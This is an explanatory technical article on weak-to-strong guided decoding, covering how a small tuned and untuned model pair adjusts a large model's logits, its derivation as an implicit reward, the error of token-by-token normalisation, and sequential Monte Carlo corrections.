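# Weak-to-strong guided decoding: steering a large language model with a small one

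## What guided decoding is and where it came from

Weak-to-strong guided decoding changes what a large language model writes by running a much smaller model beside it. The large model's weights (the numbers set during training, often many billions of them) stay the same. The method works during decoding, when a program turns a model's scores into text. Before each new word, the program adjusts the large model's scores using scores from the small one. In the most common form, the guide is a pair of small models, one with some extra training and one without, and the difference between their scores substitutes for giving the large model that training.

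### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes an unnormalised score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

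Suppose the text so far is "The soup is" and the vocabulary holds only "hot", "cold" and "purple", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7, and guided decoding steers the model by making changes of this kind.

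The program then picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so here it picks "hot" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, which gives "hot" two times in three and "purple" about one time in eleven. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that searching for the most probable text tends to produce short, repetitive passages, while sampled text drifts off topic as unlucky draws accumulate. Most systems therefore sample from a trimmed or reshaped distribution. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists the usual ways to do this: top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a threshold p, and a temperature setting flattens or sharpens the whole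 distribution.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Tuning, also called fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data, such as sample conversations, program code or human ratings of answers. Tuning can have a large effect. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on arithmetic word problems from the GSM test set. The pretrained version solved 9.6% of them and the tuned chat version 51.8%. Part of that gap presumably comes from the tuned version being better at responding to questions rather than at arithmetic, since the pretrained version struggled to address the question at all.

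### Perplexity and KL divergence

Research on guided decoding repeatedly uses two measures. The first, perplexity, describes how likely a piece of text is under a model. It is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the average negative logarithm is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as an even choice among four tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means the text is more likely under the scoring model.

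Lower perplexity does not necessarily mean better text, and a perplexity figure means little unless the reader knows which model did the scoring. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) used OpenAI's first GPT model to score second lines for couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. Lines by GPT-2 Medium, a later model of the same family, had a mean perplexity of 44. Shakespeare's own had 334, which Yang and Klein attributed to the scoring models being intended for more modern English.

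KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution Q and an original P, it is the sum over all tokens of Q × log(Q/P). Suppose a model originally gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and after some change gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions in this example gives a different value, 0.51. Many tuning methods reward the model for better answers while penalizing it for divergence from its pretrained version.

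### The problem it addresses

Tuning a very large model takes hardware that most researchers and many firms do not have. Methods that update only a small fraction of the weights need less computation but still require access to the model, and the developers of many leading models keep the weights private. An outsider may be able to see only some of the token scores, through a paid interface.

Small models can be tuned quickly and with little data. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, built a usable guide against toxic language from about 650 comments and three minutes of tuning on one graphics processor. For popular model families, a tuned small version often already exists and is free to download. Small models lack the knowledge that comes from pretraining at scale, so guided decoding aims to combine the small model's behaviour with the large model's knowledge.

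### From attribute control to tuning in general

The arithmetic first appeared in machine translation. In *Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted a German–English translation model from legal to medical documents without any translated medical text to train on. They trained two language models, one on medical and one on legal English. At each step, they subtracted the legal model's log-probabilities from the medical model's and added the difference to the translation model's. The score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose from 13.6 to 16.4. Adding the medical model alone gave only 13.7, so most of the gain came from the subtraction, which removed what any two models of English have in common and left what was specifically medical. The method still scored well below retraining the translation model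 on synthetic medical translations, which reached 22.9.

Research on controlling the tone or toxicity of text led to a similar method. One of the leading methods before 2020, the Plug and Play Language Model, was slow because it adjusted the large model's internal states several times for each token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, instead used a small model of 345 million parameters, tuned to write under either of two labels, such as "positive" and "negative". At each step they ran it under both labels and used Bayes' rule to calculate, for every candidate token, the probability that the text carried the wanted label. They raised that probability to a power, multiplied it by the token's probability under the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, and renormalised. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance and 3.1 with the older method. Comparing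 the two labels also cancels most of the small model's bias towards the subject it was tuned on. For example, a small model tuned on film reviews tends to turn every prompt into a film review under both labels.

FUDGE, published in April 2021, used a lightweight classifier instead of a second language model. The classifier reads an unfinished text and estimates how likely the finished text is to have some property, such as rhyme and meter. Yang and Klein multiplied the large model's probabilities for its 200 most likely next tokens by these estimates. On Shakespeare couplets, guided GPT-2 Medium met the formal requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned copy and 0% for the original. Mean perplexity rose from 44 to 71, a first sign that guidance can make text less fluent.

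A month later, DExperts gave the method its current form. Liu and colleagues dropped the classifier and the labels, and instead tuned two copies of a small model, an "expert" on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. They multiplied the difference between the two models' logits by a number that sets the strength, and added the result to the logits of GPT-2 Large. They then drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 innocuous prompts. Without guidance, the chance that a prompt produced at least one toxic continuation was 52%. It fell to 12% with a pair made from the smallest GPT-2 and 13% with a pair as large as the steered model. The larger pair did not reduce toxicity further, but it raised perplexity less, from 25 without guidance to 32, compared with 38 for the smaller pair.

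Contrastive decoding, from October 2022, uses subtraction for a different purpose and involves no tuning. Li and colleagues reasoned that repetition and drift are worse in small models than in large ones, so they chose tokens by the large model's log-probability minus the small one's. Used alone, this score can favor very unlikely tokens. In one of their examples, the nonsense token "NetMessage" beat every sensible candidate because the large model gave it a probability of three in a billion and the small model gave it a far lower one. The ratio between two tiny probabilities can be enormous, which is a problem for every method that uses such ratios. Li and colleagues therefore restricted the choice to tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model.

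Earlier guides had controlled one attribute at a time, or general text quality. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, October 2023) applied the sum to tuning as a whole. Its method, emulated fine-tuning, takes the log-probabilities of a large pretrained model and adds the "behavior delta", the change that tuning made in those of a small one. In the paper's example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place but names the wrong city. The large pretrained model has the facts but does not reliably keep to the question, so it is as likely to give a year as a city. The combination gives the right city.

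Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which abilities come from which stage of training. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they found that pretraining at a larger scale mostly improved factual accuracy, while tuning at a larger scale mostly improved helpfulness. They also gave a justification that the earlier work had lacked. If we treat tuning as maximizing a reward under a KL penalty, the log-ratio of the tuned to the untuned model is that reward, up to scale, and we can in principle apply it to a model of another size.

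Proxy-tuning followed in January 2024, from a team with the same first author as DExperts. It applies the DExperts equation to a small tuned model and its untuned original, without a strength setting in the main experiments. Liu and colleagues intended it as a practical substitute for direct tuning and tested it as one, on standard benchmarks for instruction-following, code, trivia and mathematics. They also point out that the sum can be read either as a large model plus the effect of tuning a small one, or as a small tuned model plus the difference between a large and a small pretrained model, which is close to contrastive decoding.

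The terminology in this field is not settled. Wang and colleagues classify DExperts as contrastive decoding and reserve the term "guided decoding" for methods that use an external classifier, a rule or a search, such as FUDGE. "Expert and anti-expert", "behavior delta" and "proxy" all refer to a pair of small models used in the same way.

### Weak-to-strong generalization and other neighbours

The phrase "weak-to-strong" has a better-known use, distinct from guided decoding. In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues asked how humans could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a weak model supervising a strong one as a stand-in. They tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then tuned the strong model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. The strong model regularly did better than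 the small one.

To measure this, they defined the "performance gap recovered" as the strong model's improvement over the weak teacher, divided by the improvement it would have made with correct labels. GPT-4 trained on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that favours confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment practice. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds that depend on the quality of the weak model and on the training objective, and warns against training the strong model so long that it fits the teacher's mistakes.

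This training changes the strong model's weights, which guided decoding never does. During training, the strong model can also learn the pattern behind the labels and ignore some of their errors. Guided decoding adds the small pair's offset, including any errors, to the large model's scores at every token, and the large model can avoid those errors only if its own scores outweigh the offset.

The measures of success also differ. Studies of guided decoding usually report how much of the gap between the untuned and tuned large models is closed, while Burns and colleagues measure the gap from the weak model's score. On the word problems mentioned earlier, Llama 2 70B guided by a 7-billion-parameter pair scored 32.0%, compared with 9.6% for the untuned 70B model and 51.8% for its chat version. That closes 53% of the gap, the lowest figure in the five instruction-tuning tests. The small tuned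 model scored 23.0% by itself, so the measure that Burns and colleagues use would give 31% for the same result.

Speculative decoding also pairs a small model with a large one, but purely for speed. The small model drafts several tokens ahead, the large model checks them all in one pass, and the program keeps those that pass. Standard speculative decoding leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged, whereas guided decoding is meant to change it. The two methods can be used together. Model merging combines models by averaging or adding their weights. *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that current merging methods need models with the same architecture and compatible weights, which rules out combining a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one. Guided decoding combines only the models' outputs, and in its basic form it requires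 only that the models share a vocabulary.

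## How a small model's preferences are added to a large model's scores

Guided decoding runs three models side by side: the large model, a small tuned model, and the same small model as it was before tuning. All three read the prompt and any text written so far, and each produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Because they share a vocabulary, the 500th logit in each list belongs to the same token, and the program can do arithmetic on the lists entry by entry. It subtracts the small untuned model's logit from the small tuned model's, multiplies the difference by a number known as the guidance strength, or alpha (α), and adds the result to the large model's logit:

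guided logit = large logit + α × (small tuned logit − small untuned logit)

Softmax turns the guided logits into probabilities. The program picks a token and appends it to the text that all three models read. It repeats these steps until it picks the token that marks the end of the text.

The offset is the small tuned model's log-probability for a token minus the small untuned model's. Subtracting raw logits, as in the formula, gives the same guided distribution. A logit differs from a log-probability only by a constant that is the same for every token at that step, and softmax ignores such constants. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so the formula also has a form in probabilities:

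guided probability ∝ large probability × (small tuned probability ÷ small untuned probability)^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program must still divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. Liu and colleagues give both forms in DExperts and interpret the ratio as a scaling coefficient for each token. The ratio is above one if tuning made the token more likely in the small model and below one if tuning made it less likely.

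### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C. The first three rows of the table give each model's probabilities at one step, and the other rows are calculated from these.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Small untuned model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Small tuned model | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ratio, tuned to untuned | 0.4 | 1.75 | 1 |
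| Offset (natural logarithm of the ratio) | −0.916 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Guided distribution, α = 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.453 | 0.114 |
| Guided distribution, α = 1 | 0.277 | 0.607 | 0.116 |
| Guided distribution, α = 2 | 0.086 | 0.824 | 0.090 |

With α at 1, multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratios gives 0.24, 0.525 and 0.1. These add up to 0.865, and dividing by that total gives the guided distribution. B is now the most probable token, at 0.607. This is below the small tuned model's 0.7 because the large model gave B a lower probability to begin with. C's probability rises slightly, even though tuning didn't change it in the small model, because the products for the other two tokens add up to less than their original probabilities.

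Alpha (α) is an exponent on the ratios, so a value of 0.5 takes their square roots and a value of 2 squares them. Tuning raised the small model's odds of B against A from 0.8 to 3.5, a factor of 4.375. Guidance multiplies the large model's odds by 4.375 to the power α, and B overtakes A once α passes about 0.47. When α is 0, the large model's scores are unchanged. A negative α steers the text away from what the tuning taught. In DExperts, Liu and colleagues used the same pair of small models to steer sentiment in both directions, setting α to 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative. They used 2.0 in their toxicity experiments as a compromise between reducing toxicity and keeping the text fluent. The main proxy-tuning experiments leave α out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

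The ratio has no upper limit, so a token that the large model almost never produces can become the most likely choice. Suppose tuning raised a token's probability in the small model from 0.0001 to 0.99, while the large model gives it 0.0002. The ratio is 9,900, and if tuning reduced the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion, the guided probability is above 0.99. Liu and colleagues saw a similar shift in their proxy-tuning experiments when they tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions to word problems that gave the final answer after four hash symbols. Guided models of 13 and 70 billion parameters then used that format in more than 99.7% of their answers, although only the small model had been tuned on it.

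### Why the method subtracts the small untuned model

The small tuned model's log-probabilities reflect everything it learned or failed to learn in pretraining, as well as the effect of tuning. A simpler method that added them to the large model's log-probabilities and left out the untuned model would therefore also add errors from the small model's gaps in knowledge.

Suppose the next token is the name of a city. The large model assigns probability 0.7 to the right city and 0.3 to a wrong one. The small model assigns them 0.2 and 0.8, both before and after tuning. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small tuned model's and renormalising lowers the right city's probability to 0.37. If the program also divides by the small untuned model's probabilities, both ratios are 1 and the right city keeps its 0.7. This is the desired result, because tuning did not change the small model's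 probabilities for the two cities.

The subtraction removes only what the two small models have in common, so any mistake the small model picks up during tuning remains in the offset. If tuning had lowered the small model's probability for the right city from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratios would be 0.5 and 1.125, and guidance would lower the large model's probability for the right city to 0.51.

The two small models therefore need to match in everything except the trait that the guidance is meant to change. In a DExperts test of a mismatched pair, Liu and colleagues kept the small model tuned on toxic comments but replaced its harmless counterpart with the large model itself. Compared with the full pair of the same size, the chance of a toxic continuation rose from 13% to 19%, perplexity rose from 32 to 52, and the text became more repetitive. They attributed this to a weaker contrast. A model tuned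 on toxic internet comments learns the general style of internet comments as well as toxicity, and a second model tuned on harmless comments cancels the part unrelated to toxicity. The legal language model served the same purpose in the translation experiments by Dou and colleagues.

### The offset as a reward

So far the formula is only plausible arithmetic. The justification by Mitchell and colleagues starts from the way developers tune models on human ratings. Let *y* stand for a complete answer to a prompt and r(*y*) for its reward, a number that is higher for better answers. Tuning looks for the distribution over answers that maximizes

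average reward − β × KL divergence from the untuned model

where β sets the price of moving away from the untuned model. If we could choose any distribution at all, the best one would be

tuned(*y*) = untuned(*y*) × exp(r(*y*) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) write out the proof in *On Giant's Shoulders*. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(candidate(*y*) ÷ untuned(*y*)) − r(*y*) ÷ β. That average equals the KL divergence of the candidate from the distribution above, minus log Z. The candidate doesn't affect log Z, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best candidate is the distribution above.

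Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(*y*) = β × log(tuned(*y*) ÷ untuned(*y*)) + β × log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used tuning method, relies on this identity. Z cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt, so developers can train a model on such comparisons without a separate reward model. The log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's then serves as an implicit reward.

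Mitchell and colleagues extend the idea to any tuned model, including one that learned by imitating sample answers and never saw a reward. For any such model we can define the reward as the log-ratio, with β set to 1, and the tuned model is then exactly the optimum for that reward. They next take the reward from the small pair and put the large model in the place of the untuned one:

target(*y*) = large(*y*) × (small tuned(*y*) ÷ small untuned(*y*)) ÷ Z

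If we treat A, B and C as complete answers, their implicit rewards are the offsets in the table: −0.916, 0.560 and 0. Applying these rewards to the small untuned model gives back the small tuned model, with Z equal to 1. Applying them to the large model gives a Z of 0.865, so the program has to renormalise. The derivation is for whole answers, but the decoding program applies the formula one token at a time, which generally gives a different distribution.

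By the same algebra, alpha divides the penalty used in tuning. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a single model before and after tuning. Raising the ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities to a power λ gives the same distribution over answers as tuning with a penalty of β ÷ λ, where β is the original penalty. A strength of 2 therefore corresponds to half the original penalty, and a strength of 0.5 to twice the penalty. This lets developers test different penalties with one tuned model instead of tuning a new model for each. The algebra still holds when a large model replaces the untuned one, but the reward still comes from the small pair of models.

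Rewards can also be added together, and so can offsets. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and mixed their implicit rewards in different proportions during decoding.

### The assumption that tuning shifts both sizes alike

The derivation shows that the target distribution is the best one for the small pair's implicit reward, with the large model as the starting point, but not that tuning the large model directly would produce the same distribution. The two would match only if tuning changed the log-probabilities of both sizes by the same amounts, apart from a constant for each prompt. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method uses the shift between the small model's untuned and tuned distributions to approximate the shift in the large one.

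The assumption is more reasonable for some kinds of tuning than for others. It would hold exactly if developers trained both sizes on the same reward with the same β and both reached the exact optimum, because each log-ratio would then equal r(*y*) ÷ β up to a constant. It can fail when developers train both sizes to imitate sample answers. Suppose both learn to reproduce the distribution of the samples, say 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for A, B and C. The large model started at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so direct tuning would multiply its probabilities by 0.33, 2.33 and 1. The small pair supplies ratios of 0.4, 1.75 and 1 instead, and the guided model gives B a probability of 0.607 rather than 0.7. The guided model therefore keeps some of the large model's original leaning towards A, which helps if the leaning reflects knowledge and hurts if it is a habit the tuning was supposed to remove. Real tuning falls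 somewhere between these two extremes.

*RAST* (2025), which transfers the effect of reasoning training from small models to larger ones, tests this assumption directly. At each token of an answer, it compares the logit changes that training produced in models of two different sizes. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Transfer was better between sizes with more similar changes, so the assumption appears to matter in practice. But cosine similarity ignores how large the changes are. Two models could score 1 even if training had changed one model's logits three times as much as the other's, and an alpha of 1 would then be wrong for that pair.

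Fan and colleagues make the looser assumption that tuning shifts the large and small models' distributions equally far at each step, as measured by KL divergence. Their program tries values of alpha from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. It keeps the value at which the guided distribution is about as far from the large model's as the small tuned model's is from the small untuned model's, measuring the divergence in both directions. In the A, B, C example, this gives an alpha of 1.0. Alpha can now vary from token to token, but the small pair still entirely determines the direction of the adjustment.

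Another way around the problem is to train the small model as part of the combination in which it will be used. Proxy-tuning trains the small model alone, then uses it as one part of a three-model sum. *CPT* (2024), short for "Consistent Proxy Tuning", instead computes the training error from the whole sum while updating only the small tuned model. The offset then becomes a correction fitted to this particular large model, so it no longer matters whether the same tuning would have changed both sizes alike. However, training requires the large model's outputs on the training data, so this method can't use a ready-made tuned model from the internet.

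### A small tuned model with more pretraining

With α at 1, we can group the same sum differently:

guided logit = small tuned logit + (large logit − small untuned logit)

Now the small tuned model is the starting point, and the term in parentheses is the difference that pretraining at a larger scale makes. In the example, the ratios of the large model's probabilities to the small untuned model's are 1.2, 0.75 and 1. Multiplying the small tuned model's 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 by these gives 0.24, 0.525 and 0.1, as before. The small tuned model strongly favours B, and the correction from larger pretraining weakens that preference. The sum can be grouped this way only when α is 1. At 0.5, it contains half of each small model's logits and all of the large model's.

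Looking at the sum this way helps explain some disappointing results with code. In the proxy-tuning experiments, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 guided by a 7-billion-parameter code model scored 65.7% on CodexEval, a test of writing Python functions. The code model alone scored 68.9%, so the correction from larger pretraining lowered the score. Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale does little to help a model that has already specialised in a domain.

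Contrastive decoding also uses the term in parentheses as its score, but has no small tuned model to add it to. Ranking A, B and C by the difference between the large and small untuned models alone would put C ahead of B, although the large model gives B three times the probability. Li and colleagues describe a related problem with the word "unicorn", which their models split into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both the large and the small model give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so the difference between them is nearly zero and worse continuations get higher scores. Li and colleagues solve this with a cutoff on unlikely tokens, which leaves "orn" as the only candidate. Guided decoding is much less prone to this problem, because a small tuned model would normally give "orn" a high probability too, and that probability stays in the product.

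Later versions of contrastive decoding preserve more of the large model's own scores. *Decoding with Limited Teacher Supervision Requires Understanding When to Trust the Teacher* (Ok, Ryu and Lee, 2024) describes a form that gives the large model's logits a weight of 1 + α and the small model's a weight of −α, where α is commonly 0.5. This is the guided decoding formula with the large model in place of the small tuned one. The DExperts test that had no harmless counterpart used the same arithmetic.

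The two methods also need different kinds of model to subtract. In contrastive decoding, a worse small model is often more useful, because the aim is to identify undesirable tendencies and remove them. Li and colleagues chose the smallest model in each family, and sometimes gave it only the last token of the prompt to make it less coherent. In guided decoding, the subtracted model should be the small model exactly as it was before tuning. Weakening it would add differences to the offset that are unrelated to tuning.

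Both methods also need a safeguard against the huge ratios that tiny probabilities can produce. In DExperts, Liu and colleagues discard the large model's unlikely tokens before adding the offset, so the small pair can only rerank the tokens that remain. Applied to the word problems above, such a cutoff could have excluded the four hash symbols. Mitchell and colleagues instead rely on the small tuned model. For tokens outside its most probable set, they fix the ratio of the large untuned model's probability to the small untuned model's at 1, so that larger pretraining cannot promote them. With a set covering 95% of the probability, factual errors fell only from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, and with smaller sets they rose to about 0.35.

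## Why choosing token by token misses the target distribution

Sampling directly from the target distribution would require Z, the sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 possible texts of 100 tokens. Guided decoding instead renormalises over the vocabulary at each step, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) calls the total at each step a local normalisation constant and Z a global one. Normalising locally can produce a different distribution from normalising globally, even when a text is only two tokens long.

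### A two-step example

Suppose a text consists of an opening, X or Y, and an ending, good or bad. The large model picks the two openings equally often, then produces a good ending with probability 0.1 after X and 0.5 after Y. X might be a phrase that usually led to a sarcastic reply in the large model's training data. The small models also pick the two openings equally often, but their endings don't depend on the opening. The untuned small model produces a good ending with probability 0.5, and the tuned one with probability 0.8.

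The ratio of tuned to untuned probability is therefore 1 for both openings, 1.6 for a good ending and 0.4 for a bad one. With α = 1, the results for the four possible texts are as follows.

| Text | Large model | Ratio | Product | Target distribution | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, good | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.105 | 0.154 |
| X, bad | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.237 | 0.346 |
| Y, good | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.526 | 0.400 |
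| Y, bad | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.132 | 0.100 |

The products add up to 0.76, and dividing by that total gives the target distribution. The decoder instead divides by the total at each token. At the first token both ratios are 1, so X keeps its probability of 0.5. After X, the products for the two endings are 0.16 and 0.36, which add up to 0.52, so a good ending has probability 0.308. After Y, they are 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1, so a good ending has probability 0.8. Token-by-token guidance therefore chooses X with probability 0.5 and ends well with probability 0.554, compared with 0.342 and 0.632 under the target distribution.

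Both methods give the same probabilities for the ending once the opening is fixed, so the whole error is in the choice of opening. The target distribution gives X less weight because its endings add up to only 0.52. The decoder computes this total only after it has chosen X, and then divides by it. Researchers knew about this weakness before large language models. *Globally Normalized Reader* (2017), a question-answering system, normalised over whole answers because models that normalise each decision separately are poor at correcting earlier mistakes.

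Stronger guidance widens the gap. The target probability of X falls from 0.423 when α is 0.5 to 0.227 when α is 2, while the decoder picks X half the time at any strength.

### The log-ratio as a value function

Choosing the right opening requires an estimate of how well the text is likely to end after each one. In reinforcement learning, a function that makes this estimate from an unfinished text is called a value function. Building on work by Rafailov and colleagues, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that the small pair already provides a value function, which is the log-ratio of the tuned to the untuned model's probability for the text so far. They use it to rank partial texts in chunk-level beam search.

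To see why this works, let *c* be a continuation of some partial text. The ratio for the finished text is the ratio so far multiplied by tuned(*c*) ÷ untuned(*c*). If the small untuned model writes the continuation, the average of that second factor is

Σ untuned(*c*) × tuned(*c*) ÷ untuned(*c*) = Σ tuned(*c*) = 1

and the ratio so far is exactly the average final ratio. In guided decoding, however, the target distribution depends on how the large model would continue, and the average becomes

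Σ large(*c*) × tuned(*c*) ÷ untuned(*c*)

which can be above or below 1. In the example it is 1 after Y, where the large model ends well as often as the small untuned model does, and 0.52 after X, where it does not. The small pair's log-ratio is a correct value function for the small model but not for the large one. Zhou and colleagues themselves note that the model doing the writing may not be able to achieve the value that the log-ratio predicts.

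The decoder agrees with the target at a given step if this average is the same whichever token comes next. This is always true for one-token answers, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. It is also true if the large model is the small untuned model and α is 1, because guidance then reproduces the small tuned model. At other values of α, even a model steered by its own offset can miss the target. The proof that α rescales the tuning penalty therefore applies exactly to the distribution over whole answers, but only approximately to the decoder's output.

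The large model can differ from the small one without causing any error if tuning did not affect the ways in which they differ. Suppose tuning changed only how polite the small model is. The large model can then know far more facts, as long as it is as polite as the small untuned model after every opening. But guidance is most attractive when the large model is much more capable than the small one, and models with such different capabilities are less likely to continue a text in the same way.

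### How large the error is

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) proves an upper bound on the error of token-by-token guidance with any value function. The error is measured as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.158 in the two-step example. After *t* tokens the distance is at most 2*t*ε, where ε limits the relative difference between a partial text's value and the average value one token later. For the small pair, ε limits how far the total at each step, before renormalising, can be from 1. For a text of 200 tokens, the bound is informative only if every total is within about 0.25% of 1.

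Zhu and Lu conclude that guidance stops bringing a meaningful improvement once ε reaches 1/(2*t*). That conclusion doesn't follow from an upper bound, and the two-step example contradicts it. In that example, ε is 0.92, well above their limit of 0.25, yet guidance cuts the distance from the target by about half, from 0.33 for the unguided large model to 0.158.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, measured the gap in a real language model. They trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, on different simple rewards such as formality or vocabulary diversity. They then steered the original with a weighted sum of the offsets from two, four or eight copies. Their measurement relies on an exact identity:

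target(*y*) = decoder(*y*) × (product of the totals at every step) ÷ Z

Weighting each sampled text by its product of totals therefore turns a set of decoder samples into an estimate of the target distribution. Hamidieh and colleagues drew 64 responses of up to 96 tokens for each of 16 prompts. The KL divergence of the decoder from the target was 0.62 per response with two copies at normal strength and 2.72 with eight copies at double strength, compared with 0.05 in the two-step example. The weights were also very uneven. In the worst case, the 64 responses to a prompt were about as informative as seven equally weighted ones, so that estimate is rough.

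However, switching to the target distribution barely changed the reward, by at most 0.03 standard deviations. Hamidieh and colleagues also compared both distributions with a model they had trained directly on the combined reward. In all six settings, the trained model was closer to the decoder than to the target distribution. With four copies and raised strength, for example, its divergence from the decoder was 19% of its divergence from the original model, while its divergence from the target was 30%. This may be because real training also falls short of the exact optimum that the target describes.

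This is good evidence that the gap can be harmless, but only for models of one size. When a small pair steers a larger model, differences between the models' continuations can add to the error. The opening also probably matters less for formality than for, say, the correctness of a proof, where one wrong early step can invalidate the rest.

### Correcting the error with many samples

The identity also gives a simple way to sample from the target without training. The program generates many texts by guided decoding and picks one at random, weighting each text by its product of totals. In the example, a text that opens with X has weight 0.52 and one that opens with Y has weight 1, so the probability of picking a text that opens with X falls toward 0.342 as the number of texts grows. The method requires generating every candidate in full, and when the texts are long, a few candidates tend to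 get nearly all the weight.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation, so the program spends less computing on texts that it will discard. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, adapted the method to language models with learned value functions, which they call twists. With the small pair's ratio as the value function, it works like this:

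1. Start with N copies of the prompt, known as particles.
2. Extend each particle by one token drawn from its guided distribution.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the total at that step, before renormalising.
4. If the weights have become very uneven, resample: draw N particles from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, then make all the weights equal again. This duplicates heavy particles and drops light ones.
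5. Continue until the texts are finished, then pick one in proportion to its weight.

In the example, about 500 of 1,000 particles open with X. The totals for the second step do not depend on which ending the program draws, so it can resample the particles before drawing any endings. After resampling, about 342 particles open with X and 658 with Y, and about 632 of the 1,000 go on to end well, which matches the target distribution.

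All three models must run on every particle, so 32 particles take roughly 32 times the computation of ordinary guided decoding, although much of it can run in parallel. The correction can also come too late. If an opening doesn't cause trouble until 200 tokens later, repeated resampling may already have left every particle with that opening. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds random revisions after resampling, which restore variety without changing the target distribution.

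Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the length of the text and shrinks with the square root of the number of particles, so doubling the length takes four times as many particles for the same guarantee. The basic version of their algorithm draws tokens from the unguided model and uses the value function only to weight the particles. Even with a perfect value function, the number of particles it requires can grow with the square root of the length, whereas guided sampling would be exact with one particle. They fix this by accepting or rejecting each new token independently of the other particles.

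Zhu and Lu's guarantee for the basic version requires a number of particles proportional to the sixth power of the largest factor by which one token can change the value. For a small pair, that factor is at least the largest single-token ratio. One token in the earlier example had a ratio of 9,900, so the guarantee would require around 10^24 particles.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and sequential Monte Carlo has worked in experiments with far fewer particles. Golowich and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-0.6B could be made to write under one prompt as it would under another, a task where they could sample from the target directly. With up to 128 particles, sequential Monte Carlo came closer to the target than reweighting finished texts did, and more particles helped. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, they used 32 particles and a separate model that scores partial solutions.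 On the vast majority of problems, sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well as best-of-N, which here generated 32 independent answers and kept the highest-scoring one.

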